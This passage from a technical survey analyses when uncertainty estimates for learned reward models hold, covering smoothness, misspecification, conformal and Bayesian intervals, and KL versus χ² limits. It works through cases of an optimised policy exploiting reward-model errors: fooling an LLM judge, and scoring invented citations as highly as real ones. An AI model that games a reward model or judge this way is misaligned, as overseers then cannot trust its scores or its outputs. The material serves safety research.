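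Smoothness is a weaker assumption. Suppose the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L·D(x, x′). Each input with many ratings then limits the reward at every other input, and these limits can be combined. For protein designs, suppose distance is the number of differing amino acids and L is 0.1. Design a has a reward of 0.6 and design b a reward of 0.3, and both have so many ratings that these values are practically certain. A new design two changes from a must have a reward between 0.4 and 0.8. If it is also three changes from b, its reward must be between 0 and 0.6, which narrows the range to 0.4 to 0.6. The estimate r̂ = 0.5 with error bound ĝ = 0.1 covers this range. No valid oracle can give a smaller bound, because rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 are both consistent with the data and the smoothness assumption. For a design six changes from a and seven from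 b, the range is the whole scale from 0 to 1.

The bound therefore becomes trivial within a few steps of the data, and covering a large space takes a lot of data. Putting every point of a 20-dimensional unit cube within 0.1 of a rated point, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, takes 5²⁰ ratings, or about 10¹⁴. The smoothness assumption also needs a distance under which nearby points have similar rewards. Adding the word "not" to a medical answer can turn good advice into dangerous advice, so if distance is the number of words changed, L would have to be close to the reward's full range.

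One could try to learn how steep the reward function is from the data. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function's slope in each direction, or a higher derivative, is never more extreme outside the data than inside. The resulting upper and lower bounds are equal on the data's support and get further apart with distance from it. For example, suppose the rated answers have up to 300 words, quality rises by between 0.05 and 0.15 per extra 100 words, and a 300-word answer is worth 0.6. The bounds for a 600-word answer are then 0.75 and 1.05. If readers lose patience after 400 words, the true value may be far below 0.75, and this can't be detected from the rated answers because they are all shorter than that.

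If the smoothness is not known in advance, confidence intervals must be wider, even between the data points. Cai, Low and Xia (2013) explain in *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* that an interval guaranteed for every function with a given Lipschitz constant must have an expected length of order n^(−1/3) for n observations, even if the actual function is smoother. An interval designed for smoother functions could shrink as n^(−2/5), but it is valid only if the extra smoothness is known beforehand. With a million observations, the two lengths are 0.01 and 0.004, up to constants.

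The same paper shows that shape constraints allow more adaptation: intervals valid for all monotone functions, or for all convex ones, can adapt to the true function. Their width still depends on which constraint is assumed. If the true function is a rising straight line, the best interval valid for all monotone functions shrinks as n^(−1/3), while the best one valid for all convex functions shrinks as n^(−1/2).

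Monotonicity would suit a pessimistic optimiser particularly well because it gives a lower bound at any distance from the data without a Lipschitz constant. If certain mutations never reduce the reward, a design that adds more of them to a rated design is worth at least as much as the rated one. Few properties of a chatbot's answers affect the reward monotonically, and the example above suggests that length doesn't.

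### Allowing for a limited misfit

Instead of claiming that the class contains the true reward, one can assume that it comes close. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) calls a class ε-uniformly misspecified if some function f in it satisfies |f(x) − r(x)| ≤ ε at every x. For linear features this means r(x) = θ*ᵀφ(x) + m(x), with a misfit m(x) of at most ε in size. Each rating now contains a misfit as well as noise, and the misfits shift the ridge estimate by V⁻¹(m(x₁)φ(x₁) + … + m(xₙ)φ(xₙ)). To stay valid, the elliptical bound needs the extra term

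ε·(1 + |φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x₁)| + … + |φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(xₙ)|),

in which the 1 covers the misfit at x itself.

Papers usually add ε√n to the multiplier β, a term that is simpler than the sum over the ratings and never smaller. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) derives this form for the error in the coefficients. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) notes that LinUCB, a standard algorithm that uses such widths to choose what to try next, can fail without the correction.

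The two interfering mutations show how large the added term can be. With true rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the best linear approximation is off by 0.3 at all three designs, so ε = 0.3. After 10,000 ratings of each single mutant, the sum over the ratings is 2, and the added term at the double mutant is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. This equals the actual error there, whereas the uncorrected bound was only 0.02. But calculating the term requires knowing that ε is 0.3, and the single-mutant ratings fit a linear model perfectly, which suggests that ε is zero.

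More data of the same kind cannot remove this term. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) shows that a loss of order ε per round is unavoidable even for a learner that chooses its own inputs. The loss can be much larger when there are many features. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) proves that a learner that tries only a few options can find one within order ε√d of the best, where d is the number of features, but must try essentially all of them to get within order ε. For 4,096 features, √d is 64, so a misfit of 0.01 could lead to a loss of 0.64, up to a constant factor.

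The misfit has to be small at every input, not just on average under p_off. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same worst-case definition, partly because the best approximation is then accurate on both the training and the test distribution.

### A missing feature

Return to the laboratory's 104 ratings, with λ = 1, and to the third mutation, which no rated design contains. Let the true weights be 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, where a negative reward means that a design is worse than the unmutated protein. The norm of these weights is 0.98, which respects the assumed limit S = 1. One reward model has features for the first two mutations only, and another has features for all three. For a design with the first and third mutations, (1, 0, 1), they give:

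| Features | Score r̂ | Uncertainty ĝ | Pessimistic reward r̂ − ĝ | True reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two mutations | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| All three mutations | 0.40 | 1.36 | −0.96 | −0.40 |

Both models have an error of about 0.8. The larger model's bound covers it, but the smaller model's bound is only a sixth of the error.

The larger model estimates the third weight as zero because the data contain no information about it. The two models therefore give every design the same score and have the same training error and accuracy on held-out ratings. A developer comparing them on these measures would have no reason to prefer the one with the valid bound.

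If the third weight were +0.8, the data would be the same and the design's reward would be 1.2. The two rewards differ by 1.6, so an oracle valid for both must have ĝ of at least 0.8 at this design. An ensemble of models that all lacked the third feature would fail in the same way as the single model.

The harmful mutation here does not change the optimiser's objective, so it appears as often as the pretrained model happens to produce it alongside the features that do earn reward. Similarly, if the features of a chatbot's reward model did not register whether a cited study exists, an answer would receive the same score and the same low uncertainty whether its citations were real or invented.

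*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) reports a similar failure in simulations with a misspecified prior. The standard method can produce inaccurate confidence bands and miss the optimum. The paper's more conservative bands help, but when the prior is correct, they are wider than the standard ones and the search takes longer to find the optimum.

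### Whether data can test the assumption

Ratings can show that realisability fails where they exist. A few ratings of the double mutant would reveal the interference. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) uses this idea to test whether rewards are linear. Its algorithm computes the confidence ellipsoid that would hold if they were, then checks it against ratings of further options. This works because the learner is allowed to try any option.

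The two-reward argument also applies to testing an assumption about the reward with a fixed dataset. Suppose r₁ satisfies the assumption, r₂ violates it, and both produce the same data distribution. Any test then rejects the assumption equally often under both rewards. If it wrongly rejects the assumption under r₁ at most 5 per cent of the time, it detects the violation under r₂ at most 5 per cent of the time, however many ratings of the same kind it uses.

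### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more modest plan is to detect unfamiliar inputs and assign them the maximum uncertainty. This needs no assumption about the reward outside the data, but it needs a reliable detector. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that such a detector cannot be learned in several settings and gives conditions under which it can be learned in others.

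*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyzes a learner that sees samples only from a familiar distribution. At test time, a fraction α of inputs comes from a novel distribution, and the learner must tell the two apart. This is not always possible, even when the two distributions have no inputs in common and the number of samples is unlimited. Infinitely many pairs of distributions are consistent with any finite sample, and a learner that guards against all of them has to treat nearly everything as novel. For α = 0.5, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below a quarter.

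Detection becomes learnable if a known distance τ separates familiar inputs from novel ones. The learner then accepts every input within τ of a training sample and rejects the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as samples accumulate. No fixed number of samples suffices in every case unless the familiar region also has a known maximum size. Detection is also possible with a known limit on how abruptly one of the two probability densities, that of familiar inputs or that of novel ones, can change. Knowing that the familiar region is convex is not enough in two or more dimensions, because most of the probability may lie on the region's boundary.

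Using a detector to reject novel inputs therefore replaces an assumption about how fast the reward changes with one about the gap between familiar and novel inputs. Each assumption needs a length scale that the data do not supply. The detection results bound the detector's average error over a fixed novel distribution. Unless that error is exactly zero, as it is for the τ-distance rule, an optimiser may concentrate on the novel inputs that the detector accepts. Even a perfect detector leaves the reward error unbounded on familiar inputs that are rarely rated.

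Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a detector with an uncertainty estimate. They assume that the estimate u is valid, up to a factor β, only where a learned energy function is low, and they cut off simulated trajectories where it is high. Their bound on the shortfall against the optimal policy is a discounted sum of 2βu along its familiar steps plus

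(2R_max/(1 − γ)) · (probability that the optimal policy ever enters the high-energy region),

where R_max is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a 1 per cent chance of entering that region adds 2 to the bound. This is a weaker assumption than validity everywhere. It still has to hold at every low-energy input, including any unfamiliar one to which the energy function wrongly assigns a low value.

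### What pretraining might justify

The rewards r₁ and r₂ may fit the ratings equally well even though one is far more plausible than the other. The true reward could favour the harmful answers in Fluri's cat-emoji example, but nobody believes it does. A defender of learned reward models can argue that pretraining supplies much of the background knowledge that makes such a reward implausible. A pretrained language model may represent a harmful answer in much the same way with or without the emoji, so that ratings of ordinary harmful answers carry over to the disguised ones. The effective class of rewards would then be small, and the learned reward would extrapolate well.

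This is a serious reply, and it probably explains much of whatever success reward models have outside their training data. But it assumes that the true reward is nearly a simple function of the pretrained features at every relevant input. Pretraining data can show which inputs people write about in similar ways, but not that inputs with similar features deserve similar rewards. A proof can also require further assumptions. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) uses a learned representation to predict the effects of interventions outside the range in the data. To identify a nonlinear effect there, it also assumes that unobserved influences enter additively and that the possible combinations of interventions and influences satisfy a further condition.

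Part of the reply can be tested without new ratings, by computing √(φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x)) for the outputs of an optimised policy and checking whether they combine directions that the rated data cover. Testing whether the reward depends only on those features requires ratings of outputs unlike the training data. A developer could fit the reward model with whole topics, styles or languages left out, measure the largest errors on them, and repeat this for many different omissions. The most relevant test inputs are those an optimiser finds when it searches for high scores with low uncertainty, but a random sample would rarely include them.

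Such tests support extrapolation to shifts like the ones tested, but they need to be large. If 300 random outputs of an unfamiliar kind show no error above the stated bound, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 candidates of the same kind would include about a hundred failures, and a best-of-N search could select one of them.

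## Conformal and Bayesian guarantees

Realisability is hard to defend for a neural reward model. Conformal prediction does not require it, but assumes that the inputs needing a bound come from the same distribution as the rated inputs, or from one that differs in a known way. Bayesian methods place a prior over a class of reward functions that may be very large. Both approaches have proven guarantees, but these are different from uniform validity.

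### Split conformal prediction

The calibration set consists of rated inputs that were not used to fit r̂. Each calibration input x with rating y has a residual |y − r̂(x)|. With 99 residuals and a target coverage of 90 per cent, q is the 90th smallest residual. The interval r̂(x) ± q then contains the rating of a new input x with probability at least 90 per cent.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the 99 calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the hundred is equally probable. This holds when all are independent draws from p_off. The new residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds q only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 per cent. In general, for n residuals and a failure probability of δ, the method sets q to the residual with rank (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. At the 90 per cent level,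 fewer than nine residuals are too few for that rank to exist, and the interval is infinite. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) add in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that without ties the coverage is at most 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1), so the interval is hardly wider than necessary. The guarantee holds for any reward model, however bad, but a bad model results in a large q.

The interval covers a rating, though, which includes noise. If the noise has median zero at every input, then whenever r(x) lies outside the interval, the rating also lies outside it at least half the time. A 90 per cent interval for ratings is therefore guaranteed to contain r(x) only 80 per cent of the time.

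Another drawback is that q is the same for every input, so subtracting it from the score changes the policy no more than the constant oracle would. A penalty that varies with the input needs a model of where the errors are large, and the conformal step then corrects the penalty's scale. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) does this for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. It fits a low quantile of the outcome, then shifts this estimate down by a quantile of its overestimates on the calibration set. This gives the lower bound that a pessimistic optimiser needs.

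### The highest-scoring candidate

This guarantee does not hold for a candidate selected for having the highest score, because selection favours large positive errors and so the candidate is not exchangeable with the calibration inputs. In the earlier example of equally good candidates with independent normal errors, q is about 1.645 standard deviations if the ratings are noiseless and the calibration set is large. The interval then contains the true reward 90 per cent of the time for a randomly chosen candidate, but only 60 per cent of the time for the highest-scoring of ten and 0.6 per cent for the highest-scoring of a hundred.

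For best-of-N, the union bound again gives a crude repair if the method is run with δ/N in place of δ. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this requires at least 9,999 calibration ratings, and with exactly that many, q is the largest residual. Similarly, if any policy is chosen without using the calibration ratings and makes no output more than B times as likely as p_off does, its failure probability is at most B times the original.

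### Weighting by density ratios

Tibshirani and colleagues make a finer correction. They assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of ratings at any given input does not. This is a fairly mild assumption about a reward, since training a chatbot doesn't alter how annotators would judge a given answer. Let π be the new distribution of inputs and w(x) = π(x)/p_off(x) its density ratio. Each calibration residual gets the probability

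w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and the remaining probability, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite residual that stands in for the new input. The half-width q(x) is the 1 − δ quantile of this weighted distribution. Coverage is again at least 1 − δ, now for inputs drawn from π, provided that π never produces an input that p_off cannot.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five input variables. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90 per cent intervals covered 90.2 per cent of test points. When they resampled the test points to shift two of the five variables, coverage dropped to 82.2 per cent. Weighting with the true density ratios raised it to 90.8 per cent. Ratios estimated with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of inputs gave 91.0 per cent. One of the classifiers, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1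 to an input coming from the shifted set, which implies an infinite ratio, so they clipped its probabilities.

That was a modest shift in five dimensions. Larger ratios cause problems even when known exactly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates the weighting with two groups of inputs, which are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose 4 per cent of the answers in the data distribution are long, while an optimised policy writes long answers half the time. Of 99 calibration answers, 95 are short, with residuals of at most 0.1, and four are long, with residuals between 0.3 and 0.5. The ratio is 12.5 for long answers and about 0.52 for short ones.

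- For a new long answer, the four long calibration answers carry too little weight. The infinite residual gets 11 per cent of the total, which is more than the permitted 10, so the interval is infinite.
- For a new short answer, the 90 per cent quantile falls on the largest of the long residuals, and q(x) is 0.5, although the model's errors on short answers are about a fifth of that or less.

The second outcome is allowed because the guarantee only covers the average over both groups. But a penalty of 0.5 is far larger than the actual error on answers that the reward model scores accurately.

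A 90 per cent interval becomes infinite when w(x) exceeds a ninth of the calibration inputs' total weight. That total averages n, so 900 ratings allow a ratio of up to about 100. If a policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the data distribution, its outputs have an average log ratio of 10, or a typical ratio of about 22,000. A finite interval at that ratio takes about 200,000 ratings. More may be needed, because the total is usually below its average when the ratios are very uneven. If the policy produces something p_off never does, the ratio is undefined and there is no guarantee. Conformal intervals therefore cannot extrapolate as a linear bound can. For example, ratings of two single mutants give no finite conformal interval for the double mutant, however many ratings there are.

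The coverage is also an average over calibration sets, and an unlucky set may give less. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) runs the weighted method at a stricter level, chosen so that coverage holds for most calibration sets. How much stricter the level must be depends on the analysis. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is about 21 on a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound scaled by the largest ratio then divides the calibration set's size by about 21, whereas the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², reduces it by less than a quarter.

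### Designs chosen by the fitted model

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new distribution is independent of the calibration data. An optimiser that fits r̂ to all the ratings breaks this assumption. Holding out some ratings for calibration restores independence only if the objective doesn't use them. If the optimiser maximises r̂ − ĝ and the held-out ratings set the scale of ĝ, the policy still depends on them.

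Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift and prove coverage for it. Their method tests every possible rating y for a designed input x:

1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n rated inputs.
2. Leave out each pair in turn, refit the reward model to the others and record the residual of the pair left out.
3. Weight that residual by the density ratio at the input left out, using the design distribution that the refitted model would have led to.
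4. Keep y if the residual of (x, y) is no larger than the weighted 1 − δ quantile.

The set of ratings kept contains the true rating with probability at least 1 − δ. The design distribution may depend on the data but not on their order, and it must stay within the support of p_off for every possible dataset. It must also describe the final choice, so if a laboratory draws a thousand designs and synthesises the one with the highest score, the relevant density is that of the highest-scoring design.

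In this application the density ratios are often known, because engineers choose the design procedure and frequently also generated the training sequences from a known distribution. Fannjiang and colleagues used fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, for which earlier researchers had measured all 8,192 variants. They trained on 96 to 384 of these and drew designs with probability proportional to exp(λr̂(x)), which is the KL-regularised optimum for a uniform reference distribution with λ = 1/α. They recommend the intervals mainly for choosing settings such as λ, since a higher λ raises the designs' predicted reward but also widens the intervals.

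With 384 ratings and a grid of 111 candidate values, the method would need 42,735 fits for one design. Ridge regression and Gaussian processes need only 385 fits because their predictions are linear in y. Even 385 fits would be impractical for a large neural reward model.

Where such a guarantee does hold for the optimised policy, it can replace uniform validity in one part of the regret proof. Suppose ratings and their lower bounds lie between 0 and 1, and for outputs drawn from the policy, a lower bound fails with probability at most δ. A failed bound exceeds the true reward by at most 1, so the policy's expected true reward is at least its expected lower bound minus δ, a noticeable loss at δ = 0.1. Using the guarantee to choose a policy is circular, because the intervals depend on the policy's density ratios and the policy is supposed to depend on the intervals. One way to avoid this is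 to fix a few policies beforehand, calibrate each with δ divided by their number, and pick the one with the best lower bound.

### Coverage at each input

An interval that covered the rating with probability 1 − δ at every input would be less exposed to selection. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Barber and co-authors, proves that for continuous inputs, no useful interval can do this without assumptions about the distribution. The ratings could be different in a neighbourhood of the input so small that the dataset almost certainly misses it, and the interval would have to allow for every such case.

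Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using their weights to get a locally smoothed version instead, in which coverage holds on average over a region around the input. A smaller region makes the guarantee more specific but leaves fewer calibration inputs to support it.

### Conformal intervals for reward models

Recent papers attach conformal intervals to the reward models used in RLHF. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to output a series of quantiles instead of one score. On a held-out calibration set, they count how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to include the observed rating, and they use this count to set the intervals for new responses. Responses with wide intervals have less influence on the policy during reinforcement learning.

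Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem assumes that the calibration data and a response sampled during training are exchangeable. Training is meant to change the policy's responses, so this assumption becomes less accurate as optimisation proceeds. They acknowledge that severe shift may affect reliability, and their experiments evaluate the estimates on the datasets' own test sets. They also prove approximate coverage at each input, but the proof assumes that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones, which provides much of what a realisability assumption would. The quantiles describe the spread of ratings at an input, and the network may predict a narrow spread because it has never seen ratings in that region, so a narrow interval need not mean low epistemic uncertainty.

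*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the shift. A language model judge reduces each response to a short description, the judgement state, and a small model predicts the reward from this state. At every iteration, the system samples fresh responses from the current policy, re-estimates the density ratio of the states, and reweights a fixed set of calibration residuals. Estimating ratios for a few states is much easier than for all possible texts. On a toy task with known rewards, coverage averaged over training was between 92.6 and 94.4 per cent for all the methods compared, against a target of 90 per cent. The intervals were 0.36 to 0.43 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

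With this compression, covariate shift has to hold for the states, so responses with the same state must have about the same distribution of rewards under the old policy and the new one. A policy that learns to fool the judge violates this assumption. Suppose the judge describes some answers as well argued, and 80 per cent of these are correct under the initial policy but only 30 per cent after optimisation. The state is the same in both cases, so reweighting the states can't reveal the change. Average coverage on a toy task is encouraging, but it doesn't test for this failure or measure how often the intervals fail on the highest-scoring responses.

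### What a posterior interval guarantees

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and conditions it on the ratings to obtain a posterior. A 95 per cent posterior interval for r(x) contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability. If the true reward is drawn from the prior and the noise model is correct, the interval contains r(x) with probability 95 per cent given the dataset. This holds for each dataset separately, so it still holds when the optimiser uses the dataset to choose x, whereas a conformal interval loses its guarantee under such selection.

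For example, let the true rewards and score errors of 1,000 candidates be independent and normal, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The posterior mean of a candidate's reward is half its score, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. The winner's interval, half its score ± 1.39, contains its true reward 95 per cent of the time, as does any other candidate's.

However, the guarantee is an average over the prior and may not hold for a particular true reward. Suppose all 1,000 candidates are worth exactly zero. The winner's score is about 3.24 on average, which gives an interval from 0.23 to 3.01, and the interval contains zero only about 6 per cent of the time. Rewards this uniform are possible under the prior but very atypical of it, so someone who believed the prior would be right to ignore this case. An uncertainty oracle would still have to cover it.

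### The worst case over plausible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, derive a guarantee about a fixed true environment from a prior. Their agent has a countable class of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far, and the true environment μ has a positive prior weight w(μ). At each step the agent selects models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over this set. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, who acts in its place. It defers at random, with a higher probability when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the agent's own pessimistic estimate, and always defers when that estimate is zero.

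Let E be an event that has never happened, such as some catastrophe that nobody has thought to specify. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. The constant c_E comes from the proof. Let μ_E be a model that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, μ_E fits the history exactly as well as μ does, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at its prior value, c_E. The posterior weight of the truth may fall through bad luck, but a martingale inequality shows that it ever drops to a fraction 1/c of its prior value with probability at most 1/c. So with the stated probability, the weight of μ_E always exceeds 1 − β. The models left out of the set hold less than 1 − β between them, so μ_E must be in it, and any policy that brings about E has a pessimistic value of zero. The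 agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

The theorem requires the model class to include μ_E, so recognising E must take no more computation than the class allows. The observed rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter further prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. These results are asymptotic and give no bound on how long convergence takes.

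The same inequality yields an uncertainty oracle for a countable class of reward functions. If the noise model is right and the true reward r has prior weight w(r), then with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w(r), r is in the top-β set after every rating. When it is, the lowest and highest values that functions in the set give to each input bound r at all inputs at once. With 1,000 equally probable functions, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires β = 0.99995. At the usual β = 0.95, the lower bound on the probability is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing.

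A bound on risk also follows from averaging an action's probability of harm over all the models, weighted by the posterior. This average is at least the true model's probability of harm times its posterior weight, and with probability 1 − δ that weight always stays above δ·w(μ). The true probability of harm is therefore less than the average divided by δ·w(μ). If w(μ) is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the divisor is 0.0005, so certifying a risk below 1 per cent requires an average below 5 in a million. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and co-authors also seek bounds on the risk of harm under an unknown true model, and they too need that model to have positive prior weight.

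That requirement is realisability again, though the class can be much larger. Cohen and Hutter suggest the set of all computable stochastic world-models, for which the assumption is innocuous. But the weight on the true model, w(μ), then becomes tiny. If w(μ) is 10⁻⁶ and c_E is 0.01, a 99 per cent guarantee needs 1 − β = 10⁻¹⁰, so the set has to keep models that almost no evidence supports. Some of these will predict disaster for nearly any unfamiliar action, so the agent relies on its mentor for a long time. Cohen and Hutter reply that a period of mentor-led actions could raise the weight on the true model before the agent takes over. They also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

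Cohen and Hutter also present no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent, but they hope their idealised one will inspire approximations. Their argument doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. A continuous prior over network weights typically gives any exact reward function zero probability, which makes the bound uninformative unless one groups similar functions together and allows for the differences between them. An approximate posterior may also leave out the model that the proof relies on.

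### Effective rewards from a distribution over rewards

A less ambitious use of a posterior is to turn it into a single number per output and optimise that. Hahami and colleagues start from a distributional reward model, which gives a probability distribution p(r | x) for each output's reward. The distribution might come from an ensemble of reward models or from a Bayesian treatment of a network's last layer. They derive two effective rewards that can replace r̂ in the KL-regularised objective:

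optimistic: α log E[exp(r/α)]

pessimistic: −α log E[exp(−r/α)],

where α is the KL coefficient and the expectation is over p(r | x).

The optimistic version comes from Bayesian averaging. Control as inference treats exp(r/α), suitably scaled, as the probability that an output is "optimal". Averaging this over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule, with p_pre as the prior over outputs, gives a policy proportional to p_pre(x)·E[exp(r/α)]. The exponential gives most weight to the high end of the reward distribution, so uncertainty raises the effective reward above the mean. This optimism comes from the exponential, not from Bayes' rule. Maximising the posterior expectation of the true reward minus the KL penalty would use the posterior mean, because that objective is linear in r.

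In the pessimistic version, an adversary replaces p(r | x) with another distribution Q to minimise E_Q[r] + α·KL(Q‖p). The KL term limits how far Q can stray from p, much as a ball of fixed radius around p would. The best Q for the adversary is proportional to p(r | x)·exp(−r/α), which shifts probability towards low rewards. If p is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the optimistic effective reward is m + s²/(2α) and the pessimistic one is m − s²/(2α). Both approach the mean as α grows, and the pessimistic one approaches the lowest reward that p allows as α approaches zero. Hahami and colleagues thereby recover three rules already used for ensembles, which take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

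Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an output a reward of 0.9 and two give it 0.1:

| α | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Normal approximation to the pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.18 | −0.40 |

If the two dissenting ensemble members are correct, the true reward is 0.1, and even the pessimistic reward is too high in every row. The normal approximation falls below 0.1 in the last row, but that value is lower than any ensemble member's prediction.

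Even with a perfectly accurate posterior, the pessimistic reward would not be a lower bound on the true reward. In the normal case it lies s/(2α) standard deviations below the mean. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.2, that is one standard deviation, and the true reward falls below the pessimistic reward with probability 16 per cent. With s = 0.02, it is a tenth of a standard deviation, and the probability rises to 46 per cent. Measured in standard deviations, the margin is smallest where the model is most confident, and an optimiser can search for outputs on which that confidence is misplaced.

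Hahami and colleagues stress that the effective reward is only as informative as the posterior used to compute it. The earlier reward model with no feature for the harmful third mutation is an example. After 100 ratings of the first mutation, with a rating noise of 0.1 and a standard normal prior on each coefficient, its posterior for a design with the first and third mutations has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At α = 0.1, the pessimistic reward subtracts only 0.0005, although the error is 0.8.

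## Conservative methods that need no pointwise bound

Optimising a reward model can be safe without a bound on its error at individual inputs. A small average error over the data distribution is enough if the policy doesn't make any input much more likely than it is under that distribution. Held-out ratings measure the average error directly, but no such measurement establishes that an uncertainty oracle is valid.

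### Average error and limited drift

Let e(x) = |r̂(x) − r(x)| be the reward error, ε² its mean square under p_off, and w(x) = π(x)/p_off(x) the density ratio of a policy π. If π stays within the support of p_off, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[e] = E_off[w·e] ≤ √(E_off[w²]·E_off[e²]) = √(A_π·ε²).

A_π = E_off[w²] equals E_π[w], the average density ratio over the policy's own outputs, so it is at most the maximum ratio C. With ε² = 0.01 and C = 25, the mean error under the new policy is at most 0.5. A policy can reach this bound. If the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on 4 per cent of the data and correct elsewhere, ε² is 0.01, and a policy that produces only the inputs the model gets wrong has a ratio of 25 and a mean error of 0.5.

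Best-of-N sampling makes an output at most N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the selected output must be among the N draws. If the base distribution is p_off and ε² is again 0.01, the bound at N = 100 is 1, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. Using the average ratio, which is about N/2 when no two outputs tie, lowers the bound only to 0.71. The true error can be nearly as large. If the reward model gives the top score to 1 per cent of all outputs, each worth 0, and scores the rest correctly, best-of-100 selects one of the overrated outputs 63 per cent of the time.

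The bound needs no assumption about the form of r. If rating noise has mean zero, the mean squared difference between r̂ and held-out ratings is ε² plus the noise variance, so apart from sampling error it overestimates ε². Limiting the ratio also rules out the policies that cause the error-regret mismatch, which concentrate on inputs that almost never appear in the data.

If the optimiser picks the highest-scoring policy among those with an average ratio of at most A, that policy's regret against any other policy in the set is at most 2√(Aε²), because the error in each policy's score is at most √(Aε²). With A = 25, guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error ε of at most 0.01. This guarantee requires a limit on the optimised policy's ratio as well as the comparator's, whereas BRAID's coverage term involves only the comparator's.

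### Why the choice of divergence matters

Suppose from here on that the rated data come from the reference policy, so p_off = p_pre. The χ² divergence of π from the reference policy is (A_π − 1)/2, so limiting χ² is the same as limiting the average ratio. A policy whose ratio never exceeds 25 has an average ratio of at most 25, and any policy with an average ratio of at most 25 has a KL divergence of at most log 25, or about 3.2 nats. The KL limit is therefore the weakest of the three.

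To see how much weaker, suppose the reward model gives the top score to a flawed region of worthless outputs and scores all other outputs correctly. For each limit, the table gives the largest share of a policy's outputs that can come from the flawed region.

| Flawed share of reference outputs | Ratio at most 25 everywhere | Average ratio at most 25 | KL at most 3.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 50% | 81% |
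| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 4.9% | 42% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0025% | 0.49% | 28% |

In the last row, the reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.001. The χ² limit keeps the policy's mean error below 0.005, but the KL limit lets it reach 0.28.

When rewards are unbounded, keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy small may not limit the expected score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected score and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The construction moves a probability of about c/t to outputs that score above t, which raises the mean score by at least about c.

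For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability t⁻³ and c = 10. The policy's KL divergence is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy at t = 1,000,000 differs from the reference on only one output in 100,000. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL divergence close to 10 nats however large t is.

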